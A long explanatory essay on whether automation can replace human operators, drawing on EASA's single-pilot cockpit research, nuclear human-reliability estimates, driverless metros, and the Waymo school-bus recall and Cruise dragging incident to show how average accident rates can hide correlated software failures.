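| The pilot flying needs the toilet | Takes over | May still be groggy |

Toilet breaks are a real problem because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, which is shorter than the longest time a pilot is planned to spend alone.

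Incapacitation was the hardest problem. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Pilots can see a colleague sweating and ask what is wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could match their performance. Cameras can track drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them. Software could watch for odd control inputs, but a pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time.

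Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, as they can during cockpit naps, though cargo flights have no cabin crew. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a fellow pilot took to notice in the 1971 study.

The second pilot also catches ordinary mistakes. Software can make some predictable checks, such as whether a pilot has entered a sensible altitude, but the researchers found no substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. A lone pilot would have to check their own work, and someone who has misread a weather report may well misread it again.

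The manufacturers told the researchers what their new cockpits were meant to achieve but not how they would achieve it. The report therefore often concludes that nobody can yet estimate how well a proposed system would work, which is different from finding that it would work badly.

The method is also stricter than a comparison of accident rates. A fleet could have a lower overall rate despite handling incapacitation worse, if it were better at something else. For example, pilots who had slept for an hour and a half might land more safely, but the researchers couldn't say whether the extra rest would leave crews less tired. They didn't estimate how many accidents each hazard would cause either, so the study cannot show whether one-pilot cruise would be more dangerous, or by how much.

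### What happened in the simulators

Two simulator trials tested parts of the idea. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine crews who each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one, a passenger became seriously ill while the weather closed the most obvious diversion airport. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated while the captain was out of the cockpit, and a second failed when the captain came back. Returning captains had to wait 15 minutes before touching anything or joining in decisions, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

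The lone pilots handled the machinery well. All nine switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, although three rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because a second alarm went off.

The lone pilots' decisions were less reliable. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot began a diversion before the captain was back on duty, and four of those crews later changed the airport. Not every change shows that the first choice was dangerous, but one pilot had chosen Lisbon without realising that it had closed, and discovered the mistake only by explaining the plan to the captain.

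Most captains also broke the 15-minute rule. Five of the nine stepped in early during the medical emergency, and six did so after the hydraulic failures. Several pilots called the rule artificial. Captains seem unlikely to hold back during a double hydraulic failure, so a safety case probably can't rely on them to follow the rule.

The captains in this trial waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar instead of sleeping, and everyone knew that an emergency was coming. No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the trial can't show how many of the errors a normal crew would also have made.

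In the other trial, the resting pilots really slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes five crews who reported to an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning. Two crews completed the planned rest. The experimenters interrupted the other three crews' rest after 67 minutes and simulated an engine fire about four minutes after the sleeping pilot woke.

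| | Planned rest (2 crews) | Interrupted rest (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to press the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Average time to release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Average time until the fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. One very slow crew accounts for most of the gap in the last row, and the researchers did not consider that step time-critical. But one of the three pilots woken early judged himself unfit to help, and the captain had to do both jobs. One in three is worrying, though with so few crews the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

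Four of the five pilots left flying reported high fatigue. They had slept only about three and a half hours beforehand and were not allowed coffee or food during the test, so a real flight might be less tiring. But the researchers managed to record the sleep of only two of the woken pilots. Both were sleeping lightly, and people who wake from deep sleep tend to be groggier.

Earlier research suggests that the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In a review, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon warn that many of the findings have not been replicated and that applying them to pilots is "hypothetical." Neither trial was large enough to be conclusive. The A320 researchers had hoped for ten crews to visit twice each, but struggled to recruit them.

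### One pilot for the whole flight

A pilot flying alone from take-off to landing has no second pilot to wake. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) conclude that the aircraft would have to detect almost instantly that the pilot was incapacitated, then choose an airport, fly there and land. It would therefore need to be able to fly itself before single-pilot flights could be safe. The pilot would mainly be there to make decisions when something unforeseen happened, after hours with little to do.

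A calculation from aviation medicine shows how much work the second pilot does. Under the "1% rule," airline pilots should have no more than a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. About a tenth of flying time is in critical phases near the ground, and the calculation assumes that the second pilot fails to take over in one out of 100 of those cases. The chance of a crash from this cause is then

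0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion per hour, the same figure as the target for flight-control software. With one pilot and no backup, incapacitation would be fatal in cruise as well, and the chance would rise to one in a million. An automatic backup would have to save 99.9% of these flights to restore the original figure.

A person on the ground could take over instead of a pilot on board, but the radio link would have to be reliable and secure against attack. Giving each flight its own ground pilot would not save any salaries. If one person watched several flights, they could face the same long periods of boredom and sudden emergencies as a pilot on board.

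Software that locates the aircraft from satellite signals also has to cope with jamming and false signals, which have already affected real flights.

### EASA's conclusion and what followed

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls during cruise was as safe as having two. Flying with a single pilot for the whole flight had further unresolved problems. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the pilots' performance and alertness, detects incapacitation and protects against security threats. Manufacturers would have to prove its benefits in ordinary two-pilot flying before EASA considered anything else.

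EASA opened a rulemaking task to allow a single pilot at the controls during cruise, but its 2025 safety plan redirected that work towards introducing the new technology in two-pilot cockpits. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that the agency is also preparing more specific requirements for AI in aviation, but using software to assist a crew is a much smaller step than replacing a pilot with it.

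Proving the equipment with two pilots first is sensible, because the second pilot can catch its mistakes while regulators collect data. It could also raise the benchmark for single-pilot flights. If a smart cockpit makes two pilots safer, one pilot using it might match today's crews but still be less safe than two pilots with the same equipment. EASA's definition refers to "today's two-pilot operations," which is the easier standard to meet.

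### The manufacturers and the unions

Manufacturers argue that modern aircraft already handle much of the work during cruise, and that better automation, procedures and training can make up for an absent pilot. In 2022, Airbus said its aims included managing drowsiness, simplifying the cockpit, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The argument is plausible for an uneventful cruise, since lone pilots in the A320 trial rated their workload as comfortable or lower until the emergency.

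Aircraft manufacturers also have a commercial interest in reducing crews, because airlines would want an aircraft that needs fewer pilots on long flights. Rutten and colleagues, however, expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours. Pilots in the A350 trial feared that under relaxed limits, a flight might be legal only if both pilots got their planned rest. Waking a colleague could then mean abandoning the trip, which would give a lone pilot a strong reason to put off asking for help.

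Unions want at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". It also presents them as the start of wider job losses among cabin crew, ground staff and controllers, and in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* it announced that it was bringing those workers into the pilots' campaign. The ITF is open about the fact that its members' jobs are at stake.

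The safety argument doesn't depend on the union's motives. Simons and Maher (2025) raise much the same medical objections as those in the EASA study, including unreliable sensors and weak evidence about waking pilots. Their paper is not fully independent of the union or the study, because the American pilots' union hosts it and Simons was a subcontractor on the EASA project. Manufacturers could answer the objections by publishing how well their monitoring systems perform.

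### Small aircraft that already fly with one pilot

Many small commercial aircraft already have only one pilot. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989, when pilots became incapacitated on 32 charter and similar flights and 32 people died, all on single-pilot flights. Over the same period, pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated 51 times, and another pilot landed safely every time.

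This is strong evidence that a second pilot helps when the first collapses, but 51 successes are too few to show how often the second pilot fails. Even with a 5.7% failure rate, a run of 51 successes would happen one time in 20. The charter figures may also exaggerate the danger, because investigators are sure to hear about a lone pilot who collapses and crashes but may never hear about one who recovers in time to land. The figures also omit hours flown, so they do not give an accident rate.

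Comparing the accident rates of small aircraft flown by one pilot and airliners flown by two would not isolate the effect of removing a pilot. Small aircraft also meet less demanding design standards, and their pilots may have less training and support. These differences could also explain a higher accident rate.

Cessna's Citation 500 series should allow a closer comparison of flying with one pilot and with two, because the FAA approved some versions for one pilot and others only for two. From 1984, it also granted exemptions that let one pilot fly the two-pilot versions. The agency had no data showing that this was less safe, and hoped the exemptions would provide safety data.

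In September 2026, the FAA ended its single-pilot training exemptions. Its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) cites safety concerns and widespread failure to follow the exemptions' conditions. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026).

Business aviation groups asked the FAA to release the data behind the decision (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026). FAA head Bryan Bedford acknowledged that the change seemed abrupt but said it was based on years of data (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026). He was also open to a new route to approval with extra training and aircraft modifications (Ryan, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, 2026).

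Even this record would need careful interpretation. If many pilots ignored the conditions, their accidents could result from flying alone, from lacking the required training, or from being the sort of pilot who ignores conditions. But an airliner safety case that depends on strict procedures should allow for people breaking them, as the captains in the A350 trial did.

### Military drones

The US Air Force compares its aircraft by "Class A" mishaps, broadly those that kill someone, destroy an aircraft or cause millions of dollars of damage. In 2014 the *Washington Post* published the mishap rates for the previous five years in *When Drones Fall From the Sky*.

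| Aircraft | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| Predator drone | about 4.8 |
| Reaper drone | about 3.2 |
| F-16 fighter | about 2.0 |
| F-15 fighter | about 1.5 |

The Reaper's rate was about 1.6 times the F-16's. The Predator's rate had fallen greatly from nearly 14 in its first dozen years, so early records can make a new kind of aircraft look worse than it will become.

These figures are weak evidence about pilotless airliners. People were flying the drones by remote control, so the comparison is partly between pilots in the cockpit and pilots on the ground with a delayed picture and a link that could fail. Designers also gave the drones fewer backup systems, since a crash would not kill a crew. Fighter pilots attempt things that no airline pilot would, so fighters are an easier benchmark to beat than airliners. A cargo drone built to airliner standards and flying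 airline routes would be much better evidence.

### Aircraft that land themselves in an emergency

Airliners have been able to land automatically in fog for decades, but their pilots choose the runway, set up the approach and monitor the landing. Emergency systems for small aircraft can handle all of these steps without a pilot. A passenger can press a button to start the system, or it can start automatically if the pilot appears unresponsive. It then picks an airport, alerts air traffic control, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop.

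Garmin's automatic emergency landing system was certified in 2020. In December 2025 it made what the company called its first landing in a real emergency, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and could still fly, but they left the system in control and it landed the plane safely near Denver.

One successful emergency landing is encouraging but provides almost no evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of achieving it. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 consecutive successful emergency landings. Engineers can stage test landings, but staging every combination of storm, damaged aircraft and busy airport is harder. A useful record would also include the times when a pilot collapsed and the system failed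 to detect it.

The system is still well worth having in a small aircraft. If the only pilot collapses and the passengers can't fly, they will probably die, so one that saved nine flights in ten would be a huge improvement. In an airliner, a second pilot can take over and nearly always lands safely, so replacing that pilot with the same system would make these emergencies far more deadly.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

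A hazard-by-hazard assessment has to estimate how well people will cope when a machine fails. Boeing's estimate for the 737 MAX was badly wrong. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed the wing close to a stall. It used only one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it, and it could keep triggering after the pilots had corrected it.

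Boeing judged that this would not usually be catastrophic because pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. Investigators for a US House committee found that the company had assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

The National Transportation Safety Board also found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the aircraft pushed its nose down, but not when a broken sensor set off other alarms at the same time. Real crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting warnings about speed and altitude.

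In October 2018, a Lion Air crew encountered the fault with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft, which crashed and killed 189 people. In March 2019 the fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people. That crew had been told about the switches after the first crash and used them, but couldn't then move the tail by hand at high speed.

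Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. If that rate had applied to all three crews, the chance of losing at least two of the flights would have been about one in 3,400. This is not an exact test of the FAA's assumption, because the Lion Air crews had not received the new instructions, but it shows that the crews recovered far less often than the FAA had assumed.

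All three flights had at least two pilots, so the accidents don't show that a second pilot is useless or that a third is essential. But they do show why the numbers missing from the EASA study matter. Before approving one-pilot cruise, a regulator would need to know how quickly a tired pilot alone in the cockpit reacts to several alarms and how often a colleague who has just woken up can help, and tests of fourteen crews in simulators can't establish either.

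Boeing's revised software relies less on the pilots. It compares two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't push the nose down harder than the crew can pull it up.

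## Operator error rates in control rooms and on trains

When the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the 737 MAX fault, it was estimating a failure probability per demand, which is the chance of failing each time a particular task comes up. Nuclear engineers rely on such estimates because most control-room operators never face a real reactor accident, so their accident rate per hour is almost no guide to how well they would handle one. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of demands a year gives the expected number of failures a year.

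### How analysts estimate operator error

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make errors. Its best-known method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), comes from a 1983 handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The analyst breaks a job into small tasks and looks up a basic error probability for each.

| Error | Basic probability |
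|---|---|
| Skipping a step in a short written procedure with boxes to tick | 0.001 |
| Skipping a step in a long procedure without boxes | 0.01 |
| Choosing the wrong control from a group that only labels tell apart | 0.003 |
| Crew fails to diagnose a fault within 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| Crew fails to diagnose it within 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| Crew fails to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| Crew fails to diagnose it within 60 minutes | 0.0001 |

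Suppose a cooling pump stops and the crew has 20 minutes to work out what is wrong before starting another pump. The chance that they fail to diagnose the problem is 0.01. If they diagnose it, the operator could still skip the step of starting the other pump (0.001) or choose the wrong switch (0.003), for a total error probability of 0.004. Moderately high stress doubles that total to 0.008 for an experienced operator following a procedure, and would quadruple it to 0.016 for a novice.

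A colleague checks the operator's work. If their errors were independent, both would go wrong with a probability of 0.008 × 0.008, or about one in 16,000. But the colleague has had the same training and is looking at the same panel, so whatever misled the first operator may well mislead the second. THERP has five levels of dependence between errors. At the "high" level, if the second person would normally fail with probability N, the chance of failing after the first person has failed is

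(1 + N) ÷ 2.

The check catches about half of the errors, which leaves an error probability of 0.004. Adding the 0.01 for diagnosis gives 0.014, or one failure in about 71 demands.

The NRC's current method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), divides a task by the kind of thinking involved. Its basic error probabilities depend heavily on whether operators have faced the situation before.

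| Kind of failure | Routine, simple task | Extremely rare event with no plan for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| Understanding it | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Deciding what to do | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Doing it | 0.0001 | 0.35 |
| At least one of these | 0.002 | 0.69 |

The last row combines the other four. The same crew could fail one time in 450 on a routine task and more than two times in three in an event like the Fukushima accident, the method's example of a rare event. Analysts then adjust for conditions such as fatigue and poor training, and add the chance of running out of time. Where research suggests that a condition makes errors more likely but nobody has measured by how much, the method multiplies the probability by a placeholder of 1.1.

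### How well the estimates matched real crews

In an international study, 14 licensed crews dealt with accidents in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Without seeing the results, 13 teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports the crews' results.

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
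| Find and isolate a leaking steam generator | Standard leak | 1 of 14 |
| | Steam pipe also broken, radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Gauges working | 0 of 10 |
| | Two of three gauges stuck too high, one pump weak | 7 of 10 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator correctly shows it open | 0 of 7 |
| | Indicator wrongly shows it closed | 7 of 7 |

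The relief valve is the clearest case. Only one indicator differed between the two groups of crews, but no crew failed in one group and every crew failed in the other, so an average error rate for "operators" would describe neither group.

The analysts generally predicted more failures on harder tasks, but they often set the probabilities for the hardest ones too low. Even without the highest and lowest estimates, their figures for the same task differed by a factor of about 10 in the cooling accidents and 30 to 100 in the leaks. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the probability of failure. According to NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), analysts tended to assume that written procedures would lead every crew to act in much the same way, but the crews behaved quite differently from one another.

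All seven crews that failed to start the emergency cooling in time started it within the next 25 minutes, apparently because the worsening readings made the problem more obvious. The analysts had been too pessimistic about dependence between failures, and many had assumed that a crew that failed once would probably fail again.

These results don't show that operators usually fail in accidents. The researchers made some scenarios unusually hard and set some deadlines stricter than those in ordinary risk studies. The sample is also too small to test low estimates of the failure rate. Even if none of 14 crews fails, the true rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. In a larger data set, from operators' simulator examinations, the NRC counted 45 failures in 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. That is close to the 1.4% in the pump example, but examination candidates know that something is about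 to go wrong.

### Comparing an operator with an automatic system

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets targets in the same units. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, they are:

| Level | Target for dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
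| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The operators who fail to start the pump one time in 71 perform at the level of a SIL 1 system. Their failure rate depends mostly on how much time they have to act.

| Time for diagnosis | Operators' failure rate | Equivalent level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | Just misses SIL 1 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 71 | SIL 1 |
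| 30 minutes | 1 in 200 | SIL 2 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 240 | SIL 2 |

Beyond half an hour, extra time hardly helps, because most of the remaining failures are slips in carrying out the task.

If 100 plants each lost a pump once every ten years, there would be ten losses a year. Operators with 20 minutes to diagnose the problem would fail about once every seven years, while a SIL 3 system that failed one time in 2,000 would fail about once every 200 years. The case for automating simple, predictable tasks with short deadlines is very strong, and reactors already shut themselves down automatically.

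The operators' figure is better founded, however, because it estimates what people do, while the SIL is a target. Ladkin (2011) explains in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that the levels set acceptable rates for random hardware failures, but that the standard gives no failure rate for software because engineers generally cannot measure one that low. A SIL 3 label therefore shows that engineers followed demanding methods, but doesn't prove that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

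Operating records don't yet provide a failure rate per demand for digital systems. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026) identifies 636 probable failures of these systems at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2023. About 77% involved hardware and 28% software, with some involving both. More than half were in radiation monitors and plant process computers, which risk models generally leave out. To calculate a rate from the rest, analysts would need to know how often the systems had to act.

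### What the comparison leaves out

The pump example assumes that someone foresaw the fault, wrote a procedure for it and installed an alarm. An automatic system can have a SIL only for a function its designers thought of. Operators may do badly in an event nobody planned for, as the 0.69 suggests, but a system with no function for that event will do nothing useful.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are likely to be the hardest. The operator also faces the same boredom and loss of skill as a pilot or driver who mostly watches the automation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

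Her argument changes the estimate of how often both the automatic system and its operators fail. If the SIL 3 system fails once in 2,000 demands and the operators are its backup, multiplying by their ordinary failure rate of 0.014 gives an estimate of seven joint failures per million demands. But if a faulty gauge caused the automatic system to fail, the operators are relying on the same gauge. When information is misleading, the NRC method assigns a basic probability of 0.3 to failures of understanding alone. Using that figure raises the estimate to 150 joint failures per million demands, about 21 times as many.

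Even so, an operator who is much less reliable than the machine can make the plant safer. Without operators, all 500 failures per million would go uncorrected. Operators who are wrong 30% of the time in the hardest cases still prevent 70% of those failures.

Operators can also make things worse by taking the wrong action, and a probability of failing to act does not include those errors. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the panel suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. As with pilots, such mistakes must be weighed against the accidents that people prevent.

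Analysts know least about human error in the most automated plants, where the question of removing people is most pressing. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* that the data behind the NRC's method come mainly from simulators and other sources specific to conventional reactors.

### Metros that run without drivers

Software has already replaced drivers on some railways. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris converted its busy Line 1 to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012. The world had more than 1,000 km of fully automated metro by 2018, according to the public transport association UITP.

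The software has a much easier task than a robotaxi's. Trains run on closed track, usually in tunnels or on viaducts, and share no junctions with cyclists. The signalling system tracks every train and keeps them apart. On modern lines with drivers, similar equipment already brakes a train that passes a red signal, so removing the driver takes away less protection than it would on an older line. Staff in a control room watch by camera, talk to passengers and send colleagues to deal with faults, so they have the kind of job Bainbridge described.

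Many cities also changed the platforms. Paris fitted Line 1 with platform doors, which open only when a train is in the station. Nuremberg instead uses sensors that detect people on the track.

Platform doors save lives whether or not the train has a driver. Chung and colleagues (2016) studied stations in Seoul, where trains generally had drivers, and estimated that doors cut suicides by 89%. A driver can do little when someone falls just ahead of the train, because a train travelling at 60 km/h needs about 107 metres to stop with emergency braking of 1.3 metres per second squared. If a city installs doors and removes drivers at the same time, the doors probably account for most of any reduction in platform deaths.

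Serious accidents on driverless lines seem to be rare, but they do happen:

- In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people.
- In Yokohama in 2019, a train set off in the wrong direction because of a broken wire and hit the buffers, injuring at least 14.
- In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train that a driver was moving by hand hit an automatic train full of passengers, injuring more than 200.
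- In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped between the platform doors and a train.

A driver might well have noticed at once that the Yokohama train was going backwards. The Kuala Lumpur crash happened when a person took over from the automation, and the Shanghai death involved a hazard that doors create. But calculating a rate from four accidents requires the distance travelled, and a fair comparison would need lines with drivers and the same doors and signalling.

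### The railway rule for new systems

French railway law allows changes like these only if the new system is "globally at least as good" as a comparable existing one, a principle known by its French initials as GAMAB or, in a later version, GAME. "Globally" means overall, so a new line may carry more risk from one hazard if lower risk from others makes up for it. This is more permissive than the hazard-by-hazard approach in EASA's study of airline crews.

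The result depends on which existing system the analyst chooses. The figures below assume equal traffic, and all are invented except the 89% reduction from doors.

| Line | Deaths at the platform edge | Other deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no platform doors | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Drivers and platform doors | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Driverless, with platform doors | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 |

The driverless line easily passes a comparison with the old line, with half as many deaths, but fails a comparison with a line that has both drivers and doors, with about 70% more. In this example, removing the drivers doubled the other deaths, but the total still fell below the old line's because the doors prevented more deaths than that increase added.

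The old line is still a reasonable comparison if the city would not otherwise install platform doors. Savings on drivers' wages may help to pay for the doors, and passengers benefit from both the doors and the automation. But the result would then support only automation with platform doors. It would not apply to a railway that wanted to remove its drivers without fitting doors, or to a main line with level crossings, where trains meet cars, animals and fallen trees that a closed metro keeps out.

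## When similar accident rates hide different risks

Like the French railway rule, a comparison of average accident rates lets a lower risk in one place offset a higher one elsewhere. Software could cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, even if the deaths it caused happened all at once or included more pedestrians.

### One fault in every copy

When one driver falls asleep, the others stay awake. Human errors can be related, since ice affects everyone on the road and pilots with the same training can share a gap in their knowledge. But thousands of people rarely make the same mistake in the same hour. Copies of a program share all their faults, so one bad update or unusual event can make them all fail at the same time.

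Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The NRC warns that design errors in digital equipment can go undetected in rigorous testing until an event or plant condition triggers them in several backups at once. Nuclear engineers have worried about such failures since the mid-1960s, according to the NRC, but older analog equipment was less prone to them because it didn't run on software.

Suppose human drivers in some country kill 100 people a year. Software would cut these routine deaths to 50, but each year there would be a 1% chance of a shared fault that killed 5,000. The expected number of deaths is then

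50 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 100,

the same as for human drivers. Yet the chance of ten years without the fault is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and in that case the records would show half as many deaths as before.

Those records would look much the same whether the software was far safer than people or more dangerous.

| Yearly chance of the shared fault | Expected deaths a year | Chance of ten years without it |
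|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 90% |
| 2% | 150 | 82% |

It would take about 300 years without the fault to show with 95% confidence that its yearly chance of occurring was below 1%. More cars would not shorten that time, because they would all run the same program. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proves a similar result for teams of software agents that share a model.

 
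In that 2026 paper, the example is a faulty model update, whose cost does not average out however many agents there are.

Companies can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few cars first and halting the fleet quickly. Suppose a faulty update to a million cars kills 100 people an hour. The toll would reach 5,000 in just over two days, but a company that halted the fleet after two hours would limit it to 200. If the company had first sent the update to only 1% of its cars, two people would have died in those two hours.

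Waymo can restrict a whole fleet, and has done so. In April 2026, it tightened weather limits on every affected car while it worked on a fix for software that might drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones. Skeptic reports that cars did so 13 times, without causing a crash or an injury.

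A staged release only catches faults that appear during the early stages. A fault triggered only by a rare storm or a satellite outage could reach every car before anyone noticed. Halting the fleet also leaves cars blocking streets, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

Using several companies' software would also limit the harm from any one fault. If five companies each had a fifth of the traffic, and each had its own 1% yearly chance of a fault that killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would stay at 100 a year. But no single fault could kill 5,000, and the chance of at least one such deadly fault in ten years would rise from 10% to 39%, so regulators would probably learn about the danger sooner. This works only if the companies don't share a vulnerable supplier or depend on the same satellite signal.

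Supporters of automation reply that one repair also fixes every copy of the software. This is an advantage for faults that cause harm gradually, because the company can fix them after the first few incidents. It helps much less with a fault that affects every car at once.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on while children might still be crossing.

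The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first incident Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, so any earlier, smaller stage of the release had not revealed the problem. Engineers identified it in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had said that updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road.

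People contributed to at least one later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No," and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

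In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's software fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. A query is a request for information, not a finding that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

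The timing of the incidents doesn't show whether the repair reduced them. When NHTSA first investigated in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, they would have driven roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide release and the completed repair, and roughly 130 million more by the end of June 2026. If half the incidents had happened in each period, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 86%. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. Even a large fall might not satisfy the regulator, because a recall is supposed to remove a defect.

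### The Cruise dragging

Software can also fail in ways that people almost never do. These failures count in an accident rate like any others, and their victims are no worse off than the victims of drunk drivers. But human crash records don't help predict how often these failures will happen or how severe they will be.

The Cruise car that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023 failed in this way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing against the signal. While she was in front of the Cruise car, it sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be clear in time. She then stopped in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her.

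The software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, but it could not predict that they would collide. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have narrowly avoided the impact, but the software took about half a second to brake hard, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

After the car stopped, its software mistook the collision for a side impact and, as programmed for that case, began pulling out of traffic almost at once, too soon for remote staff to intervene. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software didn't recognise them. The investigators concluded that nobody would expect a human driver to make this mistake, especially after feeling the car go over her.

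The same fault was present in 950 cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that it could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On Waymo's routes, human drivers would have a crash with serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. If every collision Cruise predicted caused a serious injury, this fault alone would cause 5% to 47% as many serious crashes as human drivers have from all causes. At the upper end, a fleet that would otherwise have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have only 43% fewer.

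Cruise's leaders kept the cars running after the crash, citing the company's overall safety record and the rarity of the event. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused all driverless operations two days later. Being able to halt a fleet offers little protection if the company keeps it running because its average safety record is good.

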